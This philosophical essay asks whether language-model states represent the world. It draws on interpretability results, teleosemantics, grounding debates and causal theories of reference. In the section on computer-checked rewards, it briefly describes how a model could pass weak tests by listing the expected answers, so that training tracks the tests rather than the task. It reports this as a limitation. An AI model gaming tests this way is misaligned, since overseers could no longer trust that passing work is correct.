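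Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave technical evidence for this view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In one model, they kept the 320 most active neurons out of 4,096 and set the rest to zero, which made the model's predictions only 2.9 per cent worse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same standard to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Using a small share of its neurons doesn't make a model easy to understand. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little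 more than a hunch.

The dispute is about vehicles, so it can't settle whether any of these states has content, but it does affect how much we can conclude from the bridge feature. If the autoencoder's penalty has merged or split the model's own states, the feature may not be a state that the model uses as a unit. There is no such doubt about a neuron, because it is part of the model.

### A test for misrepresentation

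Suppose we find a state that meets both conditions. We would still like to know whether the model can be wrong because this state is wrong. The test that would work on Othello-GPT's illegal moves comes from Millière and Buckner, who explain it with an example from grammar. English verbs agree with their subjects, so "The key to the cabinets" should lead to "is". Suppose a model predicts "are". The test has four steps:

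1. Train a probe on other sentences to read from the model's activity whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Apply the probe to the sentence with the wrong verb, and suppose it reads "plural".
3. Shift the activity until the probe reads "singular", and change as little else as possible.
4. Check the model's prediction again.

If the model now predicts "is", the state that the probe read as "plural" apparently caused the mistake. If the probe had read "singular" from the start, the mistake would have come from how later layers used a correct state.

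As with the Othello board, calling the state wrong assumes that it should match the subject's number. Someone could instead think it represents the number of the nearest noun. "Cabinets" is plural, so on that view the state was correct and the researchers' edit made it false. The edit still produces "is", so Millière and Buckner's test gives the same result on both views.

Suppose we look at 100 sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, and the state matches the subject in 95 of them. "Nearest noun" is then a poor interpretation of the state. But the state could also be interpreted as representing "the subject in those 95 sentences and the nearest noun in the other 5", which would make it correct every time. To rule this out, we need a reason to count the 5 as errors, and we can't get one from any record of what the state does. Millière and Buckner look for the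 reason in the state's function. Training preserved the state because matching the subject helped the model predict verbs.

Even then, there is some doubt about which standard applies. People make agreement errors, and some of these are in the training text. If a writer wrote "The key to the cabinets are missing", a model that predicts "are" breaks a rule of grammar but succeeds at its training task. Most writers follow the rule, so the two standards rarely conflict over agreement, though they may conflict more often in text about a bridge.

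### The bridge, its name, or what people write about it

The evidence from other languages and photographs makes it unlikely that the bridge feature is about the English name. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that the model has linked many descriptions and images to a single internal state, much as a concept does. But people produce photographs just as they produce sentences, so it is still unclear whether the feature is about the bridge or about what people write and photograph when the bridge is their topic.

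Information alone doesn't favour the bridge over text and pictures of it as what the feature represents, since the model has contact with the bridge only through them. The same distality problem arose for Spaun. Ryder's idea of a source of correlation is more helpful. Travellers who write in Greek and Japanese, and photographers who have never read either, produce material that fits together because they have all been to the same bridge. Neither the writing nor the photographs explain the other. If everyone had copied one guidebook, the guidebook would be a better candidate for what the feature represents.

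An experiment could provide some evidence against the rival view, that the feature is about whatever people call the Golden Gate Bridge. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that looks much like the one in San Francisco. Suppose many people post photographs of it under the wrong name, and the feature responds to them. This is a mistake if the feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if the rival view is right. Researchers could add the information that the photographer was standing in Lisbon, and see whether the feature becomes less active and the model stops drawing conclusions about San Francisco. If so, the model corrects its use of the feature in light of facts about the bridge, and not just the label.

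This would be good evidence against a crude association with a label. It wouldn't convince a determined sceptic, because there are also patterns in what people write when they discover that a photograph has the wrong caption, and a model that predicts all such text well will behave as if it were tracking the bridge itself. We would then have to look at what training rewarded to choose between the two contents.

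The steering experiments also illustrate the possibility that the feature might work as an instruction to write about the bridge rather than a report that the bridge is the topic. An instruction isn't true or false, although the model can fail to carry it out. The feature could be both, since the frog's $R$ seems both to register food and to instruct the frog to snap. But if the feature were only an instruction, weak activity for another landmark couldn't be a false report.

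### Conceptual roles

According to conceptual role semantics, by contrast, a state's content comes from its connections with other states. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this view to language models in 2022. As Millière and Buckner explain their argument, concepts such as justice or a perpetual motion machine have no clear referent but are still meaningful because of their place among related concepts. People use these concepts when they write, so text contains a great deal of evidence of how they are related. A language model could learn these relations without ever seeing anything.

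Work on the connections between features gives this idea some support. Grindrod describes how a model completes the sentence "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is..." Features for capitals and states become active, then a feature for Texas, which makes "Austin" more likely. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the Texas feature is about Texas partly because it leads from Dallas to Austin.

Millière and Buckner raise several difficulties. Ned Block, who developed an influential version of the theory, required a concept's role to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. Block also wondered whether a role is content or only helps to determine it. And it isn't clear that statistical connections amount to inferences. When Ava infers that Austin is the capital, she takes one fact to support another, and inferring Houston would be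 a mistake. A connection that only makes one word more likely doesn't set a standard for what counts as a mistake. The intermediate Texas step makes the process look more like an inference than a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" would, but it doesn't set that standard either.

### Fodor and Lepore against holism

If all of a concept's connections contribute to its content, the theory is a form of holism, which seems to make content very unstable. Suppose Ava thinks the bridge closes to pedestrians at night and Ben thinks it doesn't. Their concepts of the bridge have different connections, so under holism those concepts have different contents. Ava and Ben then aren't disagreeing, because they aren't thinking about quite the same thing.

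Holists usually reply that the two concepts are similar enough. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that holists have no respectable notion of similarity to rely on. A language model may seem to provide one, because it represents words as vectors, and we can measure the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Grindrod explains that Fodor and Lepore thought this only moves the problem. Two words can be close in one space and far apart in another. "Lobster" is close to "spider" in a space that reflects anatomy, and close to "champagne" in one that reflects menus. Distances within Ava's space also don't measure how close her concept is to one in Ben's.

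Grindrod and two colleagues reply that people who work with these spaces compare them by which words are nearest to a given word in each. Suppose the five words nearest to "bridge" are "tunnel", "river", "road", "span" and "ferry" in one space, and another space has "toll" in place of "ferry". Four of the five match, so the two spaces capture the meaning of "bridge" in nearly the same way, even if one has 300 dimensions and the other thousands.

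This works for words because we can recognise "river" in both spaces by its spelling, but features have no spelling. To compare the neighbours of two bridge features, we first have to know which feature in one model corresponds to the river feature in the other, and on a holistic theory that correspondence depends on those features' own neighbours. Finding the pairing that makes the two networks match best overall might give us a usable measure of similarity, but as with English and German word lists, a match between two networks doesn't determine what either is about.

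### Do features defeat holism?

The discovery of millions of features suggests an alternative to holism. Perhaps the meaning of "king" consists of simpler features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, rather than its relations to "queen" and "prince". The autoencoder rebuilds the activity for "king" by adding up features, so these may seem to be the parts of its meaning.

Grindrod thinks this confuses parts of a vector with parts of a meaning. If we print each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns, we can rebuild many words from the same columns, but the columns aren't units of meaning. People can interpret features, which counts in their favour, so Grindrod looks at what they respond to. In the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from *Moby-Dick*, four features are clearly active at "growing" in one small model. One responds to forms of "grow",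 one to words ending in "-ing", one seems to predict words like "myself", and one responds to verbs that involve the body. The first feature captures much of the word's core meaning, but it is hardly simpler than the word itself. Other features respond to air conditioning systems or sports injuries. An autoencoder with 34 million features has far more features than English has words, so it doesn't need to find a small set of basic meanings.

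Grindrod concludes that we should place features alongside words in one network of similarities, not underneath them. This proposal faces a difficulty because there is always a third direction between any two, which would give the network infinitely many features. Grindrod replies that most of these directions mean nothing, and that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. If Cammarata is right that neurons are the natural units, the difficulty disappears, because a model has a finite number of neurons.

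The argument succeeds against the simple view that features are atoms of meaning, but it gives holism only modest support. Grindrod describes the picture of meaning that language models suggest but doesn't claim that it is true. Even if a model arranges its features holistically, their content might come from something else, such as the bridge's role in producing the training data.

### From concepts to beliefs

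Even if the bridge feature is about the bridge, it doesn't amount to the thought that the bridge is closed. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes, such as believing that the bridge is closed, wanting it to be closed, or supposing that it is closed to see what would follow. If the concepts for killing and for humans are active together, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which, we wouldn't know whether it was a goal, a belief or a supposition. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies differs from lying.

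Chalmers would like researchers to build "thought loggers" that record a system's important attitudes over time. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, he proposes looking for *generalised* attitudes, which even a thermostat might have if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. A thought logger would have to record whole propositions, which feature labels usually don't express. Its entries would be correct only if the system's activity already had the content they ascribe to it, so the log couldn't explain what gives the activity that content.

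Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a belief-like state must generally be accurate, cohere with other such states, work the same way across different subjects, and guide what the system does. The altered Claude's published answers show at most the last of these, so by this standard they don't establish that it believed it was a bridge. We could test coherence by asking the model whether it could also be a computer program, or whether it had ever been to Paris.

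Researchers have looked for a state of this kind by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some of these probes did worse than chance on negated statements. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe later work that may explain why. It found two relevant directions, one for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. A probe that mixes the two directions calculates

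$$s = at + btp,$$

and answers "true" if $s$ is positive. For plain statements this is $(a+b)t$, which has the right sign if $a$ and $b$ are positive. For negated statements it is $(a-b)t$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the probe gets every negated statement wrong, although it was perfect on the plain ones.

Friedman and Duede think that better probes wouldn't be enough, because a probe can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A cook who can't remember whether a guest is allergic to nuts may accept that she is and leave nuts out, without believing it. Acceptance guides action as belief does, and it may also be fairly coherent. But if the cook were betting on the allergy instead of preparing dinner, he would stop treating it as a fact, whereas a belief would stay the same until he got new evidence. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with how a system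 behaves across many situations, with different stakes and evidence, and to interpret its internal states in that light.

Friedman and Duede are right that activity recorded in one kind of situation can't reveal this difference. But researchers could also run their probes while varying the stakes, and Friedman and Duede want to combine the two methods. Two systems might give the same answers in every situation anyone has tried, one because it keeps track of the bridge and the other because it has stored the answers. Only their internal states, not their behaviour, would then distinguish them.

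## A language model before and after training on feedback

What training rewarded partly determines whether the bridge feature is about a bridge or about what people write. Developers usually train the same network in stages that reward different things. After pretraining, it can only continue text plausibly. Post-training then turns it into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. If content depends on learning history, the network's states might be about patterns of words after pretraining and about bridges after post-training.

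### What each stage rewards

During pretraining, the loss for each token depends on the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{next token} \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Suppose the training text contains the question "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" 100 times. The right answer is no, but 70 of the writers say yes. If the network gives "yes" a probability of $p$ and "no" the rest, its average loss is

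$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $p$ is 0.7. A network that gave "yes" a probability of only 0.05 would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be 2.11. So pretraining rewards the network for repeating the myth about as often as people do. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind* that this stage puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth.

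In post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the network to favour the ones they prefer. One method, direct preference optimization, calculates the loss for a preferred answer $A$ and a rejected answer $B$ as

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{P(A)}{P_0(A)} - \beta\ln\frac{P(B)}{P_0(B)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

$P_0$ is the probability an answer had before this stage, $P$ is its current probability, and $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far the network drifts from its starting point. If the raters prefer $A$, the answer "no", and the network starts with 0.3 for $A$ and 0.7 for $B$, the initial loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, swapping the two probabilities lowers the loss to 0.17, even though the network then contradicts most of the writers it learned from.

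Developers can also train a model without raters when a computer can check the result. For example, the model writes a program, the computer runs it, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails.

### The vector grounding problem

Harnad's imaginary learner, with only a Chinese dictionary to learn from, went from symbols to more symbols. A language model goes from vectors to more vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how these vectors could refer to things in the world without relying on people to interpret them. They think part of the confusion about this comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for five different things:

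- **Referential grounding** connects a representation of dogs to dogs.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a dog. This was Harnad's solution.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- **Communicative grounding** is what two speakers do when they make sure they are using "dog" in the same way.
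- **Epistemic grounding** connects the word to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. An image of a dog inside the system is another representation, so we still have to explain what makes it about dogs. The same is true of other words, other speakers' thoughts and entries in a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a small exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) thinks the problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind.

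Coelho Mollo and Millière draw mainly on teleosemantics to propose two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Without the second condition, the account wouldn't explain how a state could be wrong.

They think language models easily meet the information condition. The models learn from text written by people who have dealt with the world, so the text carries traces of it. Even word order can carry such traces, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the order of the events. The connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have told them about it.

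The selection condition is harder to meet. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. The octopus knows no English and has never encountered a coconut, but it is extremely good at finding patterns. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Even if they never notice, its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to them. The castaways' signals carried plenty of information about coconuts, but the octopus learned only which signals follow which.

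### Can predicting text be enough?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting text can't give a system representations of things like skin and rashes. In his view, a system's parts get their functions from what the whole system is supposed to do, so we can work out what the system represents by asking what information its job requires. The job of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was to continue text in likely ways, which required information about words and their order.

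GPT-3 got 64 per cent of the questions right on a trivia test. It may have done so by representing facts, such as that John followed Richard I as king of England. But it could also have succeeded by representing that sentences saying so are common. Butlin prefers this second explanation because he would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too. He also doesn't think people can give GPT-3's states new content by using it to look up facts, because that use doesn't explain why it has those states, just as propping a door open with a dictionary doesn't explain why the dictionary has pages.

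Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system can perform one function by performing another. Hearts help keep animals alive by pumping blood, and a network might predict words by keeping track of the things they describe. This could require much less storage. If a text expresses 1,000 facts in 50 ways each, a network could memorise 50,000 sentences, or learn 1,000 facts and 50 ways of expressing them. Training would then favour states that track the facts. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which predicts moves using states that match the board.

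Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that a prompt can set a new task. In one experiment, researchers gave language models a few colour words with the numbers that specify each colour on a screen, then asked for the numbers for another colour word. The correct answer depends on what that colour is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may work out the task from the examples and, in effect, optimise for it without any change to its weights.

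The argument from economy works better for Othello than for ordinary text, because writers, unlike lists of legal moves, can be wrong. The most economical way to predict them may be to track what they believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that pretraining probably gives states this kind of function only in limited domains. But repeating misconceptions is weaker evidence than Butlin supposes, since a model that tracks the facts would still repeat the myth about the Great Wall when imitating people who believe it.

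### What human ratings add

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider post-training a clearer case. Suppose raters judge answers only by accuracy. Training then strengthens whatever states help the model give true answers, and these states persist because they carry information about the world. A state can have the function of carrying such information and still sometimes be wrong.

The octopus would be in a similar position if the castaways rewarded it with a fish whenever its advice about opening coconuts worked. Some of its internal states would then persist because of how coconuts behave, although it would still receive nothing about coconuts except telegraph signals.

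In an earlier article, Grindrod objected that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as training on feedback determined whether a model has intentionality, since pretraining gives models most of their abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is has little to do with whether its states have content, so a simple animal's states can have content even if a much more capable machine's don't.

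That answer is fair, but it leaves a problem about individual states. A dog feature that forms in pretraining doesn't gain a new function just because the model is later post-trained. Biologists think feathers first evolved for something other than flight, perhaps warmth, and gained a new function when selection began to preserve them because they helped with flight. Similarly, the dog feature gains a new function only if feedback preserves or strengthens it because it helps the model say true things about dogs. If the raters judged only answers about tax law, the feature's function may not have changed.

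*Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the features of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together. In its account, fine-tuning (further training, such as training on people's ratings of the model's output) then redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings.

The robot frog shows why this is plausible. Suppose the raters compare 100 pairs of answers and are right about 97 of them, but share a misconception about the other 3. A state that matches the truth leads to the preferred answer 97 times, and a state that matches what the raters believe does so all 100 times. If training is sensitive to the difference, it will favour the second state. Careful raters who look things up will make fewer mistakes, but the reward still depends on what they believe. Some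 developers use other AI models as raters, which makes the link between the reward and the world less direct.

However, it is hard to represent human beliefs about dogs without representing dogs. To know that Ava believes her dog is outside, someone must be able to think about dogs. The challenge is more convincing if it means that the model represents which sentences people would accept, because a system could track that without representing what the sentences are about. In *What do Large Language Models Represent*, Ruyant defends a related view, that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed, and not the world directly. He treats them as models in the scientist's sense, so his question is closer to what people use them to represent than to whether their states have content of their own.

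*Do LLMs Really Represent the World* also argues that, at least where understanding is concerned, a system can deal competently with the world without having representations directed at it. If so, a chatbot's good advice about coconuts isn't by itself evidence that its states are about coconuts.

### How a chatbot could share our concepts

Butlin is more optimistic about chatbots than about text predictors, because a chatbot can have a job that concerns the world. His example is a medical chatbot whose job is to diagnose a patient and recommend what to do. It receives only text, but it fails if it diagnoses shingles in someone who has an allergy, even if those words were likely to come next in the text. It therefore needs information about the patient's skin to do its job well.

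It also needs concepts that it shares with its patients. Butlin relies here on social externalism, the view that the content of a person's concept can depend on how other people use the associated word. This is why someone who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles still has beliefs about arthritis. He describes three ways in which this could work for a chatbot:

- It could defer to others. If it called a mark from a felt-tip pen a "tattoo" and the patient corrected it, it would change how it used the concept as well as the word.
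- It could treat its concept and the public word as automatically referring to the same thing. People do this when they first hear of "prairie style" architecture and begin to wonder what it looks like.
- It could use what people say as an instrument. If one of its states becomes active when patients say they have a headache, the state will usually match their headaches.

If this is right, a chatbot can rely on people's beliefs and still have concepts of the things those beliefs are about, since people rely on one another in the same way. But all three mechanisms presuppose that the chatbot has concepts, which is why Butlin first argues that it has a suitable job. Søgaard objects that the mechanisms don't favour chatbots over text predictors. The people who wrote the training text can serve as experts, and a network that calls pen marks "tattoos" will predict their sentences badly, so training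 will change its weights. Butlin's case for treating the two differently therefore depends mostly on their jobs.

A teleosemanticist who wants original content needs the chatbot's results to affect its training, for example through a reward when later laboratory tests confirm its diagnosis. A job that exists only in a company's plans isn't enough, because the chatbot's function would then come from the company's intentions.

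### When a computer checks the result

The claim that fine-tuning redirects a model towards human beliefs fits training on human ratings better than training on rewards for programs that run correctly. Suppose the task is to round prices to the nearest pound, with halves going up. Python's built-in rounding function turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but many people expect it to give 3. Raters who only read the program might prefer one that uses this function, but that program fails when the computer runs it on a price of £2.50.

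Here training favours a state that tracks what the function does over one that tracks what people think it does. Whoever wrote the test only had to know that 2.5 should become 3, and could have been as wrong as anyone else about the function. So at least some training directs a model's states at something other than word patterns and human beliefs.

This result is limited because checks of this kind work best for programs, proofs and games, and rewarding a model for correct programs doesn't make its dog feature about dogs. The tests may also be too easy. If they use only five prices, a program that lists the five answers will pass, and training may favour states that track the tests rather than the task. The robot frog had the same problem when its training included no pellets.

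A reward for the final answer also gives little information about the steps that lead to it. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but Millière and Buckner report that the validity of these steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical steps. We therefore can't assume that the internal states that produce a written step have the content its words suggest.

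In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly "alien", in that its states might track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't match any human concept. They also ask which part of a system has the content when a language model works with a memory, a search tool and a computer that runs its programs.

### Images and bodies

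Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a robot body is necessary for a model to refer to things in the world, because a model that handles only text can acquire suitable functions through feedback. They also argue that neither is sufficient, and give three examples.

CLIP, a model from 2021, learns to match photographs with their captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so it is doubtful that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond what matching requires. Other models, such as Flamingo, attach an image network to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The language model keeps whatever reference it already had, and the images add none. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model breaks an instruction down into simple actions and other software carries them out. If the robot drops a cup, the language model's weights stay the same, so its states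 gain no new function from being connected to a robot.

RT-2 differs because its developers trained the model itself to turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. States of the model can therefore persist because they help it move objects successfully. Newer robot models learn in a similar way. The results that matter in this kind of training involve physical objects, such as cups and shelves, rather than computer programs.

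The argument about SayCan is convincing if content requires a learning history, but the argument about CLIP is less convincing. If a network can predict moves by tracking an Othello board, another might match captions with photographs by tracking the dogs that explain why certain words and shapes go together. Coelho Mollo and Millière would need to explain why the first network can track the world indirectly and the second cannot.

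### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard sorts views about language models by whether, on each view, the models have inferential semantics, which concerns relations among expressions, and referential semantics, which concerns relations between expressions and the world. He finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
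| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, from internal models of the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, from chains of communication |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, from human feedback |
| 6 (his own) | Yes | Yes, from both internal models and external causes |

He puts Searle in the first position, Rapaport in the second, and Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth. He was responding to the 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), doesn't claim that only chatbots can refer, and its argument about Othello-GPT means that Coelho Mollo and Millière don't quite fit the fifth position.

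Søgaard suspects that people who hold the first two positions disagree mainly about what to call "syntax". Networks are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to learn how expressions are related, whether or not we call the result syntax. He bases his case for internal models on the similar geometries of different networks.

He argues against theories that appeal only to external causes by imagining two networks that learn from the same text but start with different random weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked "slams" with "door" and the other because it has linked "Benny" with "door". The first seems to understand the sentence better, although both have the same connections to the world. This is a good objection to the view that any causal connection is enough, but teleosemanticists also ask what information each state carries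 that explains why it persisted, and that differs between the two networks.

Søgaard holds that colour words get their reference from internal structure and that names get theirs from chains of speakers. Allowing more than one source of reference is sensible, but he doesn't say what happens when the sources conflict.

### Identical networks with different histories

Søgaard's main objection to giving chatbots a special status is that identical networks could then differ in whether they understand language. If a pretrained network, A, is already so good at conversation that fine-tuning doesn't change any of its weights, the resulting network, B, is identical to A. Yet according to Butlin, B can understand language and A can't. Søgaard considers it absurd that, if people shared copies of both online, some would understand language and others wouldn't, even though no one could find any difference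 between the files.

The case is plausible. Some training methods adjust a model's weights according to the difference between the reward for each attempt at a task and the average reward for that task. If a model already passes every test, each attempt scores 1, the average is 1, and the difference is 0, so the weights don't change.

A defender of the historical view can deny that A and B differ here. Feedback gives a state a function if the state persists because of the feedback, but B would have had the same states without it. The defender's answer would change if developers tried many versions and kept B because it passed. Søgaard notes that companies select models for their abilities in something like the evolutionary sense.

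This reply doesn't cover a case that Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine, in which post-training does change a network, and another network reaches exactly the same weights by coincidence after pretraining alone. They accept that the second network's states lack whatever content the first network's states got from feedback. If a third network got the same weights from a random number generator, its states would have no content at all, like Swampman's when he first appears. They add that even a little further training would start to give its states content.

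Søgaard also imagines that one company trains a copy of a model to avoid sexism, another trains a copy to be socialist, and both copies end up with the same weights. Suppose both kinds of training strengthened a state that responds to complaints about women's low pay. A historical theorist may have to say that this state represents sexism in one model and exploitation in the other. The theorist could reply that training counts only when it has enough influence. Søgaard answers that a change in the hundredth decimal place of one weight could then decide whether a model understands anything. The best response is that functions, like baldness, have borderline cases, and that a model can gain functions for one subject at a time.

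Identical things can differ in what they are about, as identical photographs can be of different twins. It would be stranger for them to differ in what they understand. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states and outputs refer, so the objection affects them less than it affects Butlin, who is concerned with understanding. Søgaard's own position has a similar consequence. If chains of speakers fix what names refer to, two identical networks could use "Benny" to refer to different people if they learned the name from text about different people.

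One drawback of the historical view is that no experiment on a network's present states could establish that they have content, because the probes and edits that researchers used on Othello-GPT would give the same results for all these identical networks. Someone who lost the training records might never be able to find out. Another drawback is that content couldn't make a network answer more accurately than its duplicate, because the two always give the same answers. Content could explain only how the answers came to be correct. In the network that learned from feedback, the states are there because they led to true answers, while in the duplicate from the random number generator, their match with the world is a coincidence.

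## A chatbot that writes about Aristotle

Suppose a student asks a chatbot who taught Alexander the Great, and it writes, "Aristotle taught Alexander." Does "Aristotle" in this answer refer to Aristotle? Training on feedback may or may not have given some state in the network the function of tracking facts about him. But people have used versions of the name for the same man for more than two thousand years. Perhaps the chatbot's word refers to him because of that history, even if nothing in the network is about him.

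### What the octopus can't learn

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use their octopus to argue that no system can learn meaning from linguistic form alone. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as sounds, marks or pixels. Let $E$ be the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. Meaning is then a relation that pairs expressions with intents:

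$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

The argument runs as follows:

1. Communicative intents concern things outside language, such as coconuts.
2. Training on form supplies only members of $E$, never the pairs.
3. The members of $E$ don't contain enough information to work out the pairs.
4. So a system that trains only on form can't learn meaning.

The octopus's replies are convincing for a while. When one castaway describes a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because the other castaway often said this in similar exchanges. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail to help. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but many have also learned from pictures and feedback,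 so their success doesn't refute a claim about systems trained on form alone.

Bender and Koller also stress that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. To conclude that its word "coconut" doesn't refer to coconuts, we need the further premise that a word refers only if whoever produces it can identify the referent. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, distinguish whether a system can learn how words relate to things from whether its words stand in that relation.

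Some critics reject the first step of the argument and hold that meaning consists in conceptual roles, which text does reveal. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that words refer to things outside language, but they deny that a speaker has to know what those things are.

### How a name reaches its bearer

The premise about identifying the referent has a respectable history in descriptivism, the view that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. In Searle's version, "Aristotle" means roughly whoever fits enough descriptions such as "the teacher of Alexander", "the author of the *Nicomachean Ethics*" and "the most famous philosopher from Stagira". A chatbot can produce all these descriptions, but they consist of more words, so they seem to raise the same problem as Harnad's dictionary.

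The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that descriptivism is wrong about human speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt one of his examples. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But his message is a false claim about Peano.

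Kripke proposed that names refer through a chain of communication. Parents name their baby and talk about him to friends, who talk about him to others. Someone who overhears the name "Feynman" in a marketplace can then refer to Richard Feynman, even if they couldn't tell him apart from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. The first use fixes the reference, and each later speaker borrows it from an earlier one.

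Hilary Putnam made similar points about words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. But if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have said something false, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

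Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. A model trained on the sentence about Peano receives a word with a history, not just a shape, and that history leads back to Peano whether or not the model has access to it. If companies on Earth and Twin Earth had trained identical networks on identical texts written before anyone knew water's chemical makeup, each network's word "water" would refer to a different liquid.

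When ants happen to trace the sentence about Peano in the sand, their marks don't refer to anyone, because the ants don't belong to a community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think the main question is whether a language model belongs to such a community. They leave it open, but argue that isolation from the world doesn't rule it out. They imagine Izzy, who spends his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to exchange messages through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy uses Peano's name in a message, he seems to refer to Peano. The example is persuasive about isolation, but Izzy is human and presumably means to join the conversation. His case doesn't show that something with no such aim could be a link in the chain of uses that connects the name to Peano.

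### Does the chain need intentions?

Kripke also required that someone who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the aardvark. If a chatbot can't intend anything, the chain seems to break when it gets to the chatbot.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce refer anyway. He distinguishes learning a name from using it later. On his view, it is enough for later uses that the speaker doesn't intend to depart from the established use, and a system with no intentions easily meets this condition. The speaker doesn't have to intend to refer to a particular person they can identify, since Luke would fail this test. Nor does the speaker have to intend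 to refer to whoever others refer to, because people mostly use names automatically.

Learning a name is more demanding, because something has to ensure that the learner's future use of the name continues other people's use of it. An intention ensures this in people, and Koch argues that a language model's design does the same, since engineers build the model to use words as they are used in the training text.

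*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses internet posts as data about which words follow which, not as sentences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in Kant's books without caring what Kant meant. But this objection would also apply to a photocopier, which responds only to light and dark. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that what matters is that the machine reliably turns words into copies of those words, not how it responds to ink.

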